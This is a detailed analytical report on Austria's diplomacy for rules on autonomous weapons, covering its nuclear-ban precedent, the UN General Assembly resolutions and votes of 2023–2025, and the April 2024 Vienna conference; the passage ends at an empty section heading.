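# Austria's diplomatic campaign for rules on autonomous weapons

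## The 2014 Vienna conference on nuclear weapons and the method Austria took from it

Austria is campaigning for a treaty on autonomous weapons systems. It has pressed the case in expert talks in Geneva, in the UN General Assembly in New York, and at a conference it hosted in Vienna in April 2024. An autonomous weapons system, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them based on sensor data, without further human intervention. UN texts often use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems". The Israeli Harpy drone is an early example. Its crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy air defences, and the drone circles there, searches for radar signals and dives onto a radar it detects. The crew chooses the area and the kind of target, but not the particular radar. Software that only proposes targets falls outside the definition. IR Review's *Austria in the 21st Century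 Oppenheimer Moment* cites Lavender, an Israeli system that marked 37,000 people as potential militants. A human still approved the strikes, though one officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target.

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to all weapons. An attacker must distinguish fighters from civilians, must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the expected military gain, and must take feasible precautions. These duties fall on people, and the dispute is over whether a commander can meet them without knowing exactly what the weapon will strike or when. It is also disputed who is responsible for a wrongful attack.

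States have mostly debated rules on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers, through attached protocols. Government delegations discuss autonomous weapons there in a Group of Governmental Experts ("the expert group"). The CCW works by consensus, so any participating state can block a decision. The UN General Assembly decides by vote, and each of its 193 members has one vote and no veto. Draft resolutions on weapons go first to its First Committee, which handles disarmament and security, and then to the full Assembly. A resolution does not bind states as a treaty does, but the Assembly can use one to open treaty negotiations, as it did for nuclear weapons in 2016 with Austria among the main sponsors.

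### From Oslo to Vienna

Those negotiations produced the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons of 2017, which bans nuclear weapons for the states that join it. The method behind it had five parts:

1. Describe the weapon by what it does to people.
2. Host a conference open to all states and to civil society.
3. Issue a text on the host's own authority.
4. Gather signatures for that text.
5. Move to a forum where no state has a veto.

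Parts of this method are older than the nuclear campaign. In *Disarmament, arms control and non-proliferation as an example* (2024), Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian diplomat who organised the 2014 conference, describes the campaign against anti-personnel mines in the 1990s. Austria and like-minded governments, working with the Red Cross and campaign groups, weighed the long-term suffering that the mines cause against their military usefulness. This led to the Ottawa Convention of 1997, which bans them. Kmentt acknowledges that more states would have accepted a weaker rule, but the group preferred a strong and clear prohibition.

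The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states and, in Article VI, obliges its parties to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. At the treaty's 2010 review conference, the parties agreed by consensus to express "deep concern at the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons". *The Humanitarian Initiative and the TPNW* (Kmentt, 2021) recounts how non-nuclear states and campaigners spent the following years building on those words.

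Norway held the first conference on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons in Oslo on 4–5 March 2013, with 127 states. The Norwegian chair only summarized the findings, chiefly that no state or international body was likely to cope with the immediate emergency after a nuclear explosion. Mexico held the second in Nayarit on 13–14 February 2014, with 146 states. Its chair went much further. In his summary, which appears in NPT Briefing Book's *Documents Related to the Conferences on the Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), he called for a diplomatic process, with a specific timeframe, towards a legally binding instrument. He reasoned that states had in the past outlawed weapons before eliminating them.

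Austria hosted the third conference on 8–9 December 2014 in Vienna's Hofburg palace, with delegations from 158 states. The United States and Britain attended for the first time, and China sent an unofficial representative (Reif, *Nuclear Impact Meeting Is Largest Yet*, 2015). India and Pakistan attended this meeting, as they had the earlier ones. Civil society groups took part in the conference, and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) held a separate forum the weekend before (Reaching Critical Will, *Third Conference on the Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons, Vienna 2014*, 2014). At the conference, the Holy See dropped its position that a minimal nuclear deterrent was acceptable until disarmament was achieved.

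Survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki testified in Vienna, as did victims of nuclear tests. Experts covered health, climate, food supply, migration and the economy, and the Austrians widened the agenda to the risk of an explosion and to the state of the law. The conclusions are in Austria's *Vienna Conference on the Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2014):

- An explosion could have regional or even global effects, and could threaten the survival of humankind.
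- Fallout from past tests had harmed women and children disproportionately and was still measurable in the atmosphere.
- Human error, cyberattacks and high alert levels made an accidental or unauthorised explosion possible.
- No state or organisation could give adequate help after an explosion in a populated area, and probably none ever would.
- No comprehensive rule of law prohibited possession, transfer, production and use everywhere.

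The argument for abolition builds on these findings in two steps. If nobody can help the victims, prevention is the only protection. And if the harm is catastrophic, even a low probability is too high, and the risk remains as long as the weapons exist. The argument does not address whether nuclear weapons also prevent wars, and critics attacked it for that omission.

### The pledge and its signatures

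Austria cleverly issued two texts at the end of the conference instead of one. The first was a cautious chair's summary, presented "under the sole responsibility of Austria" so that delegations did not have to negotiate it line by line. Kmentt, who chaired, recorded that many delegations wanted a new treaty banning nuclear weapons, while others preferred a step-by-step approach beginning with a ban on nuclear tests and on the production of fissile material. Unlike the Mexican chair, he did not call for a process to ban the weapons.

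The second text was the Austrian Pledge, which Austria gave "solely in her national capacity", expressly without binding any other participant. In it, Austria called on NPT parties to pursue "effective measures to fill the legal gap" that left nuclear weapons without a ban, and promised to help governments, international organisations and campaigners to do so. It also promised to work with them "to stigmatise, prohibit and eliminate" the weapons. The phrase "effective measures" comes from Article VI of the NPT, so Austria could present the pledge as a way of carrying out that treaty. The text does not mention a ban treaty or a negotiating forum, although, as the disarmament analyst Rebecca Johnson noted, many read it as a commitment to a process towards a ban. The vagueness probably helped, because a government could sign without deciding what kind of treaty it wanted.

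Austria sent the pledge to all UN members in January 2015 and asked for their support. On 18 May it renamed the text the Humanitarian Pledge, because it no longer belonged to a single country. By then 86 states supported it, according to Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Austrian document on nuclear abolition supported by 86 nations* (2015). Four days later, at the close of that year's NPT review conference, Kmentt put the total at 107, a figure in ICAN's *107 states endorse the pledge as the Review Conference ends* (2015). By 7 December it was 120, according to the UN General Assembly's *Humanitarian pledge for the prohibition and elimination of nuclear weapons* (2015), the resolution that turned the pledge into an Assembly text. Later accounts give either 127, which was the total in 2016 while states were still joining, or 135. European Leadership Network's *Alexander Kmentt* gives 135 without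 a date, and this is most likely the final total.

More governments voted for the text than signed it. The Assembly passed the 2015 resolution by 139 votes to 29, with 17 abstentions. Still more governments, 159 in all, joined a milder statement that Austria delivered in April 2015. It deplored the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons but did not mention a legal gap. Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, joined the statement but not the pledge.

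### The move to the General Assembly

The 2015 NPT review conference, which also worked by consensus, failed when the United States, Britain and Canada blocked the draft outcome in a dispute over the Middle East. NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* describes how supporters of the humanitarian approach then turned to a working group of the General Assembly. In 2016 a majority in that group recommended negotiations.

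The First Committee passed the proposal in October 2016 by 123 votes to 38, with 16 abstentions. ICAN's *UN votes to outlaw nuclear weapons in 2017* (2016) quotes the mandate, which was to hold a conference, open to all UN members, to negotiate a "legally binding instrument to prohibit nuclear weapons" as a step towards abolishing them. The full Assembly confirmed it in December as resolution 71/258, by 113 votes to 35 with 13 abstentions. The opponents included most nuclear-armed states and most of NATO, and any one of them could have blocked the proposal under a consensus rule.

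The United States, Britain, France and others boycotted the talks, which opened in March 2017. On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted for the treaty, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported. The Netherlands, the only NATO member taking part, cast the only vote against it, and Singapore alone abstained. Article 1 bans parties from developing, testing, producing, possessing, stockpiling, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. The treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021, after fifty states had ratified it.

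By the end of November 2026, the nuclear weapons ban treaty had 75 parties and 26 further signatories, according to allAfrica's *Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer* (2026). None of the nine nuclear-armed states is among them. The NATO countries, South Korea, Australia and Japan are also missing, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026).

### Kmentt and the case for active neutrality

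Kmentt has worked on both the nuclear weapons campaign and the one on autonomous weapons. He organised the 2014 conference, developed the pledge and was one of the architects of the treaty. The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, named him Arms Control Person of the Year in 2015. After serving as Austria's ambassador to the European Union's security committee, he took a sabbatical at King's College London and wrote a book on how the treaty came about. In June 2022 he presided over the first meeting of its parties, in Vienna. He headed disarmament at the foreign ministry when Austria brought its first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 and hosted the 2024 conference, and he still held that post in March 2025. He is now Austria's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, where the expert group meets.

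Kmentt explains why Austria does this work in his 2024 article, which he wrote in a personal capacity for an Austrian political science journal. Austria has been neutral since 1955. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, he argues, Austrians discussed security mainly as a choice between keeping neutrality and joining NATO, and since almost no party wanted to reopen that question, they hardly discussed security at all. Yet neutrality restricts only Austria's military actions, not its diplomacy, mediation or work on international law. Kmentt insists that disarmament is security policy in Austria's own interest, not pacifism, because a small country is safer where law restrains stronger ones. An active record would also help Austria answer the frequent charge that it free-rides on its neighbours' defence.

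He thinks neutrality gives Austria two advantages. Disarmament is a niche where a small state can make a substantial contribution globally, and Austria has more room to push for new law than EU members in NATO, which have to align their positions with their allies, above all the United States. He applies the second point to autonomous weapons, where he sees other EU members as tied to NATO's internal thinking.

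The nuclear record mostly supports Kmentt's point about alliances. In April 2015, Australia answered the humanitarian statement on behalf of 26 states, 22 of them NATO members, saying "There are no short cuts". But Austria was also freer to act because it had no nuclear weapons or nuclear guarantee to give up. Kmentt also had an institutional interest in the argument, since he was complaining partly that the defence budget had grown sharply after 2022 while the foreign ministry could expect no such rise.

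### A ban without the states that have the bomb

Opponents made their main objection before the treaty existed. The American delegation in Vienna rejected a ban and a fixed timetable, and said step-by-step work had cut the US stockpile by 85 percent since 1967. Australia told the same conference that disarmament needs "engaging, not alienating" the states that would have to disarm. In 2016 Germany said it was unrealistic to expect effective disarmament without the states that have the weapons.

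Kmentt first replies that the objection is circular. Nuclear-armed states refuse to join because the treaty will not eliminate any weapons, and it cannot eliminate any because they refuse to join. He also argues that a ban was the one potentially transformative step non-nuclear states could take without the nuclear-armed states' consent, and that it creates a stigma and a legal basis for later elimination. In his view, states are more likely to give up a weapon that is illegal and morally unacceptable than one that governments keep praising. He cites the conventions on biological and chemical weapons as cases where prohibition provided the basis for elimination.

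The circularity is real, but pointing it out does not bring disarmament closer. The precedents are also weaker than they look, because Washington and Moscow helped to negotiate both conventions. The mine ban is a better precedent. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, yet Kmentt credits it with a significant fall in mine use and civilian casualties. But the stigma against mines did not stop Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states from giving notice in 2025 that they were leaving the convention, citing the threat from Russia.

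Kmentt concedes that the nuclear-armed states and their allies have been moving away from disarmament, and he expects any reversal to take a long time. Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reported that the treaty's first review conference ended on 4 December 2026 with a declaration against "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence". The declaration also expressed alarm at growing reliance on deterrence and at the modernisation of arsenals. The treaty has so far given its members a clear common rule, but there is little sign that it has changed what the nuclear-armed states do.

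Two further criticisms matter for autonomous weapons. Seth Baum (2015), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, saw some truth in the complaint that looking only at humanitarian effects neglects reasons not to rush disarmament. A smaller role for nuclear weapons might make conventional war more likely, and rapid cuts might upset the balance of power. Kmentt answers that governments should weigh an unproven belief in deterrence against the knowledge that deterrence can fail. Other critics say that stigma works mainly on democracies, where voters and campaigners can press the government, and so favours autocracies. Kmentt mostly defends this pressure rather than denying that it is uneven, arguing that open debate is how democracies work and that progress on human rights and climate has come the same way.

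### How far the nuclear case carries over

The procedure Austria used for nuclear weapons is easy to apply to autonomous weapons, though the weapons themselves present difficulties. A single state can block agreement in the CCW, as it can in the NPT review conferences, but a majority can act through the General Assembly, as it did on nuclear weapons.

Delegates in Vienna in 2014 could listen to survivors and look at measurements of fallout, but autonomous weapons had no comparable record of documented victims when Austria took the matter to the UN General Assembly. Campaigners therefore had to argue largely from what the weapons might do. The harm also depends on how the weapons are used, unlike the harm from a nuclear explosion over a city. A Harpy that strikes an isolated radar site, for example, may endanger no civilians. Supporters of autonomy expect faster and more accurate attacks,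 so a purely humanitarian case is open to dispute, and the campaign relies more on accountability and on the moral objection to letting a machine decide to kill.

Autonomous weapons are also harder to define than nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapon is a recognisable object, so Article 1 could list what a party may not do with it. Because autonomy is a function, the same drone may wait for an operator's command on one flight and pick its own target on the next, after a software change that no inspector could see from outside. IR Review notes that states have no agreed definition.

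Autonomous weapons can also be cheaper to build than nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapon takes scarce material and a large industrial programme, which is part of the reason only nine states have one. A simple autonomous weapon needs a cheap drone, a camera, a processor and software that anyone can copy, so armed groups can get one as well as armies. That makes rules more urgent, but it also makes a treaty less useful if it lacks the main producers or means of verification.

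Nearly every state that joined the nuclear ban had already renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT, so it gave up no military option by joining. No earlier treaty has required states to renounce autonomous weapons. A government that accepts a ban on them may therefore be giving up weapons it could afford and might want, particularly if it has a larger neighbour. Austria does have one advantage it lacked in 2014, because no state has spent seventy years building its defence doctrine around autonomous weapons.

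## The General Assembly resolutions and the Secretary-General's report

Austria began its work on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly in October 2022, when it delivered a joint statement by 70 states in the First Committee. The statement required no vote and was not binding, but Austria could see from it which governments might back a resolution.

A year later, in October 2023, the campaign gained two prominent allies when UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), jointly appealed for new international law. Guterres asked states "to conclude by 2026 a legally binding instrument", as quoted in *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023) by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 250 campaign groups. They renewed their appeal on 25 August 2026, warning that the world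 was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", as The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. They wanted bans on some systems and restrictions on others, and ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026) noted that they did not ask for a blanket ban.

States will miss the 2026 deadline. In November 2026 the CCW parties agreed to develop rules by 2028 but did not firmly commit to binding limits, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

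### What the first resolution asked for

Austria tabled the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in October 2023. Kmentt (2026), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium*, names ten partners: Belgium, Brazil, Costa Rica, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, the Philippines, Sierra Leone, Sri Lanka and Switzerland. Belgium is the only NATO member among them, and none has nuclear weapons.

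The UN General Assembly adopted *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) as resolution 78/241 on 22 December 2023. Its preamble affirms that international law, including the UN Charter, international humanitarian law and human rights law, applies to these weapons. It lists the dangers that worried the sponsors: an arms race, a lower threshold for starting conflicts, and the spread of the weapons to armed groups. It also acknowledges that new technologies could help protect civilians in some circumstances.

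Four operative paragraphs follow, the part of a resolution in which the Assembly decides or requests something:

1. The Assembly stressed the "urgent need" to address the concerns about autonomous weapons, "in particular through" the expert group in Geneva.
2. It asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of states on these concerns and on the role of humans in the use of force, and to report to its next session.
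3. It asked him to invite views from international organisations, the ICRC, campaigners, scientists and industry as well.
4. It put autonomous weapons on the provisional agenda of its next session.

The Assembly did not open negotiations, as it had done on nuclear weapons in 2016. The resolution did not define autonomous weapons, prohibit any of them or call for a treaty, and it left out Guterres's deadline. Stop Killer Robots welcomed the vote but regretted that the text did not call for negotiations.

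The fourth paragraph, which appears procedural, gave the sponsors a standing place on the Assembly's agenda, and Russia voted against it for that reason or a similar one. When the First Committee voted on separate paragraphs, Russia also opposed the invitation to outside organisations, a reference to work on human rights, and a paragraph acknowledging international and regional conferences on the subject. It abstained on the other paragraphs put to the vote.

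### The Secretary-General's report

Guterres published his report, document A/79/88, in the summer of 2024. Governments had sent 58 submissions, some of them joint, and the ICRC, campaign groups and other organisations had sent 33. Austria's input included the chair's summary of the conference it had hosted in Vienna that April.

Most governments accepted that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, that people remain responsible for using them, and that nobody may use a weapon that cannot comply with the law. They disagreed about whether existing law is enough. Many wanted a treaty that would ban some systems and regulate the rest, known as the two-tier approach. Others, including Russia, thought states only needed to apply the rules they already had. Governments also disagreed about how to define the weapons, how much human control to require, and whether human rights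 law belonged in the discussion.

Guterres sided with the governments that wanted a treaty. He repeated his call for a binding instrument by 2026 that would prohibit autonomous weapons that work without human control or oversight and cannot be used lawfully, and regulate all others. His conclusion does not bind states, but Austria could cite it. When Austria introduced its next draft in November 2024, it said the text was "taking into account and reacting to" the report and its recommendations, according to the United Nations' *In Nearly 50 Separate Recorded Votes, First Committee Approves 15 Drafts*.

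### Two days in New York

In that second resolution, 79/62 of 2 December 2024, the Assembly convened two days of open consultations in New York in 2025. States were to discuss the report, including proposals that the expert group had not examined in detail. The mandate, quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), required the talks to proceed "in full complementarity with" the expert group's work. The Assembly also added international criminal law to the bodies of law that apply to these weapons, and reaffirmed that states must not use any weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law.

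Opponents contested much of the text. The United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain* lists 19 paragraphs on which the Assembly voted separately before adopting the whole resolution, and all 19 were kept. The main concessions had come earlier, during the drafting. According to Stop Killer Robots, a small number of "highly-militarised states", which the coalition does not name, demanded changes that greatly narrowed the resolution.

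That episode complicates the case for moving to the Assembly. No state has a veto there, so Austria and its partners could have kept the stronger draft and still won the vote. They seem to have preferred a larger majority, and perhaps the votes of some major military powers, to a more demanding text. A government that cannot block a resolution can still get changes to it if the sponsors want its support.

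The consultations took place on 12–13 May 2025. Officials from 96 countries attended, along with UN agencies, the ICRC and campaign groups, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). Austria (2025) called the meeting "an important bridge" between the Assembly and Geneva, and suggested that states outside the CCW might join it or take part as observers. These remarks suggest that Austria was not preparing to abandon the Geneva talks. Kmentt says the process also let the expert group's chair hear a wider range of views.

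### From "conclude" to "commence"

The third resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), was adopted as resolution 80/57 on 1 December 2025. It went further than the two earlier resolutions by calling on the CCW parties to work towards completing the set of elements for an instrument that the expert group was developing, "with a view to future negotiations". It also praised the group's rolling text as "a significant milestone".

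The sponsors made concessions in other parts of the 2025 resolution. In 2024 the Assembly had noted Guterres's calls to "urgently conclude negotiations" on a treaty. In 2025 it noted his calls to "commence" them, and added his remark that the work under the CCW was moving in the right direction. This change may partly reflect realism, since states could hardly finish in 2026 a negotiation they had not begun. But the resolution also dropped the explicit reference to international criminal law and scheduled no second round of consultations. It only encouraged states "to conduct further exchanges", without setting a date or format. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) called the result "a modest approach".

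A year earlier, Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) had described the New York consultations as "a new forum under UN auspices". That description made a two-day meeting sound more substantial than it was, and the 2025 resolution did not renew the consultations.

### The votes

All three resolutions passed easily. The figures give the states in favour, against and abstaining, in that order.

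| Year | Resolution | First Committee | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 78/241 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| 2024 | 79/62 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 2025 | 80/57 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |

In 2026 the First Committee backed a fourth resolution with 163 votes in favour (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

In all six votes from 2023 to 2025, between 90 and 93 percent of the states that voted or abstained supported the resolutions. Campaigners emphasised the rises in the number of votes in favour, and Human Rights Watch pointed to the "record number" in December 2024. But the totals depend heavily on how many delegations are present, and the record 166 was the lowest share of the six.

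The changes in voting have been among the major military powers. Russia voted against the text every year from 2023 to 2025. In the 2023 committee vote, India also opposed it, while China and Israel abstained, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. The United States voted in favour. In 2024, only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted no. In December 2025, the United States, Israel and Burundi joined the opponents and China abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). India neither opposed the 2025 text nor abstained on it.

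The American reversal matters most. In 2023 the US delegate told the First Committee that Guterres's report could contribute to the expert group's work, and asked that it be balanced and include the views of all UN members. But the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023) also records her saying that the United States would not support a parallel process outside the CCW and thought the time was "not right" to begin negotiating a binding instrument. It preferred the draft articles it had submitted in Geneva with six allies, which set out how existing humanitarian law applies.

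The 2025 text stayed within the first limit but pushed against the second, because it mentioned future negotiations. That phrase may have reduced American goodwill, but it probably does not explain the whole change. A new administration had taken office in January 2025, and on the same day as the vote on this text, the United States also voted against a broader resolution on military uses of AI, which did little more than convene informal exchanges in Geneva. Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi also voted against that resolution. In November 2026, the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures in Geneva, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

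Austria has also lost sponsors among NATO members. Stop Killer Robots listed 43 co-sponsors in 2023, including Austria, and 15 of them belonged to NATO, among them Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. The 2024 list had 27 states, three of them in NATO (Belgium, Croatia and Norway). The 2025 list had 31, and Belgium was the only NATO member. Most NATO governments still vote for the resolutions, though Poland abstained in December 2025. Their growing reluctance to co-sponsor fits Kmentt's view that allies have less room than a neutral state to press for new law.

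### Russia's case for Geneva

Russia's objection concerns the forum as much as the weapons. Its delegate told the First Committee in 2023 that the resolution was "aimed at undermining" the expert group, which he called "the only and best forum" for the subject. He said the group includes all the key states doing research on autonomous weapons, balances humanitarian concerns against legitimate defence interests, and works by consensus. He added that it had produced results, including eleven guiding principles, and that a second forum would divide the discussion.

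The Russian delegate also argued that autonomous weapons could work more efficiently than human operators and reduce the likelihood of error, and that the draft ignored this. He said international law already covered these weapons and needed no updating. Russia therefore opposed both a binding instrument and a moratorium.

The point about participation has some merit. Rules that the main producers have helped to write are more likely to affect what they build, and the nuclear ban shows the risk of proceeding without such states. But Russia's argument for consensus is hard to separate from its opposition to any treaty, since a consensus rule lets it block one. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Action Treaty* (2024) accused "a handful of major military powers" of exploiting that rule to stop proposals for a treaty.

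There is also little sign that the resolutions have weakened the expert group. In each one, the Assembly directed states back to the talks in Geneva, and in 2025 it urged more countries to join the CCW. The United States, like Russia, preferred the CCW in 2023 but still voted yes, so a government could evidently support the text without giving up its position on where the talks should take place.

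Iran, which abstained in 2023, had different complaints. Its delegate said that the draft did not define the weapons and that human rights did not belong in a First Committee text. He also objected to a preamble paragraph that mentioned an event from which some UN members had been excluded. The complaint about definitions is fair, but it was strange to demand a definition in a text that only requested a report.

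### Kmentt's case for New York

Kmentt answered the objection about forums in April 2026, in a speech to a disarmament meeting of the ASEAN Regional Forum, which brings together Asian and Pacific governments and their partners. He said one forum "is not enough" for the whole subject. Austria therefore works in the CCW, the General Assembly and the UN Human Rights Council at once.

Kmentt first argues that the Assembly's resolutions "democratize" the discussion, because every UN member can take part, not only CCW parties with the staff to follow the talks in Geneva. About a third of UN members are not parties to the CCW, and he told his audience that the share was particularly high in their region. Few countries are developing autonomous weapons, but he expects everyone to face the consequences because the weapons will sell at relatively low prices and spread easily.

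The second argument is that the expert group concentrates on how to apply international humanitarian law, which leaves out how the weapons might affect peace and security, how they might spread, and what human rights law and international criminal law require. Kmentt notes that governments will also use autonomous weapons outside military operations. Human rights law would apply to a police force that deployed one in peacetime, but a treaty based only on the law of armed conflict might not. He adds that escalation through misunderstanding clearly falls within the First Committee's mandate.

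He is plainly right about the membership rules, but it is less certain that participation has widened in practice. The 96 countries at the New York consultations were about half the UN's membership and fewer than the CCW's 128 parties, so attendance alone does not show that many new countries took part.

The argument about subject matter correctly describes the gap in Geneva, but the Assembly has done little to fill it. The Assembly gave the wider questions two days in 2025, while the expert group had up to 20 days of meetings across 2024 and 2025. The resolution the Assembly passed four months before Kmentt spoke also dropped its explicit reference to international criminal law, one of the two bodies of law that he says are neglected in Geneva.

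### What a non-binding vote can change

The resolutions are not binding, so any effect they have would be indirect, most plausibly through pressure on the expert group. Kmentt says they set "clear expectations" for the group.

The best evidence that the First Committee's votes helped the Geneva talks comes from November 2023. The committee voted on 1 November, and on 17 November the CCW parties, including Russia, agreed by consensus that the expert group should "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument, though "without prejudging its nature". The timing suggests that the vote helped, because states that wanted to keep the subject in Geneva had a reason to show that talks there could produce results. The timing is not proof, since the CCW parties had to settle the group's next mandate that month anyway. No similar effect followed the committee's second vote a year later. The CCW parties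 met within days of it and finished on 15 November 2024 "without notable progress", according to Stop Killer Robots.

The size of the majorities is also a poor measure of how many governments want a treaty now. Voting for a report or a consultation commits a government to almost nothing. In September 2025, 42 states told the expert group in a joint statement that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of its rolling text. Two months later, 156 voted for Austria's resolution. The two figures are not fully comparable, because fewer states attend the Geneva sessions and some treaty supporters may not have joined the statement. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that many states in the majority support the process but have not committed to a treaty.

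The Assembly could go further and open treaty negotiations by majority vote, without Russian or American consent. Austria took that route on nuclear weapons but has not done so on autonomous weapons. The resolutions have weight in Geneva partly because governments that dislike the Assembly know the subject could move there. That threat weakens if Austria and its partners keep softening their texts to hold the majority together. Carrying it out would require a greater commitment from governments than voting for a report, and negotiations would probably start without the United States and Russia.

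## The April 2024 Vienna conference on autonomous weapons

Austria held its conference, "Humanity at the Crossroads", in the Hofburg on 29–30 April 2024, four months after the General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons. Governments were still writing their submissions for the Secretary-General's report. At a webinar two weeks before the conference, Kmentt said he wanted a broader discussion than the expert group's mandate allowed, with more states and more of civil society, and hoped it would put pressure on governments to develop new rules. VCDNP's *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2024), a page from a Vienna disarmament think tank, summarises his remarks. He also told Klare (2024), in *Diplomatic Debate Over Autonomous Weapons Heats Up*, that he wanted the conference to gather expert material for the report and prompt states to send in their views.

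Austria had held an earlier online conference in September 2021, meant to contribute to the expert group's work. Foreign Minister Alexander Schallenberg already hoped then that it would be the first step towards a treaty, according to *Austria's conference on autonomous weapons offers bold support for a ban* (Acheson and Pytlak, 2021).

### Regional meetings and a rival in Maryland

Five governments hosted regional meetings in the 14 months before Vienna. Most of the meetings ended with a call for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Human Rights Watch's *Resounding Support for a ‘Killer Robots’ Treaty* (2024). Luxembourg hosted one of them. The other four were outside Europe:

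- **Costa Rica, February 2023:** 33 Latin American and Caribbean states signed the Belén Communiqué, committing themselves to negotiate new law.
- **Trinidad and Tobago:** the Caribbean Community, CARICOM, issued a declaration with the same commitment.
- **The Philippines:** Kmentt counts this meeting among those that consolidated support for regulation, but Article 36's *Why the new UK government should support a treaty on autonomous weapons* lists no joint regional position from it.
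- **Sierra Leone, 17–18 April 2024:** the West African bloc ECOWAS agreed a communiqué in favour of negotiating new law, less than two weeks before Vienna.

The nuclear campaign had gone through three global conferences. In the autonomous weapons campaign, many governments from Latin America, the Caribbean and West Africa came to Vienna with a regional position already agreed. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Bilgeri (2024) calls the Vienna conference the "culmination" of the regional series. He is an Austrian diplomat in Geneva and co-moderated one of the Vienna panels.

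The United States held a meeting of its own on 19–20 March, at the University of Maryland. About 150 people attended, from nearly all of the 52 states that had signed its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary commitments. Klare called the two events "dueling assemblies", but Austria described the American process as "complementary and valuable" in its submission to the Secretary-General. Campaigners were critical, and Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch said that such voluntary commitments "only pave the way for a future of automated killing".

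Austria's parliament also backed the government, urging it in an all-party motion on 17 April to keep working for a binding instrument. On 28 April, the day before the conference opened, Stop Killer Robots, the Austrian Red Cross and the Dutch peace organisation PAX held a civil society forum in partnership with the government, as Article 36's *Vienna Conference* describes.

### Two days in the Hofburg

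More than 1,000 people attended, including delegates from 144 states. The foreign ministers of Albania, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Sierra Leone joined Schallenberg, and Pope Francis sent a message. Stop Killer Robots' *Vienna conference affirms commitment to new international law* called the conference the biggest gathering on the subject outside the UN. The coalition brought 60 campaigners.

Four expert panels followed the high-level opening. The conference programme, *Humanity at the Crossroads* (2024), lists their subjects as the technology and the future of conflict, human control and legal accountability, human dignity and the ethics of algorithms, and the effect of these weapons on people's wider relationship with technology. An Austrian official moderated each panel with a colleague from the Netherlands, whose ambassador chaired the expert group, or from one of three regional hosts,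 Sierra Leone, the Philippines and Costa Rica. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapon Systems* has the full list of speakers. No minister from a major military power sat on either of the high-level panels.

Schallenberg opened by calling autonomous weapons "the Oppenheimer moment of our generation" and asked states to ensure that humans decide who lives and who dies. In a speech published by the ICRC (2024), Mirjana Spoljaric, the Red Cross president, asked for bans on autonomous weapons that target people directly and on those whose behaviour the user cannot predict. She wanted limits on the design and use of all other autonomous weapons. She also argued that a treaty would be worthwhile even without the great powers, because the seven new treaties on the law of war that states had adopted in three decades had influenced government policy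 and the arms industry even where some states had not ratified them.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in DeepMind, gave the keynote. He called the CCW "completely paralysed" by its consensus rule, according to Computer Weekly's *Global majority united on multilateral regulation of AI weapons*. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on risks from AI, called the Geneva process "a dead end" and wanted a treaty negotiated in the General Assembly. He said such a treaty would not stop anyone from building defences against autonomous weapons.

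Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, agreed that voluntary measures would not be enough. Besides the consensus rule, she blamed the major powers' lack of political will to engage, their distrust of the multilateral talks, and continuing disagreement among states about basic terms. Moving to a different forum would remove the veto but would not solve these other problems.

NATO membership evidently did not prevent Norway from taking Austria's side on the substance, though it may have affected the list of co-sponsors in New York. Norway's state secretary, Eivind Vad Petersson, said existing humanitarian law was not an "empty room", but that states needed a binding instrument to clarify how it applies, and a binding ban on weapons that operate outside all human control. He also argued that breaking humanitarian law makes military operations less effective, and gave Gaza as an example.

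### What the major military powers did

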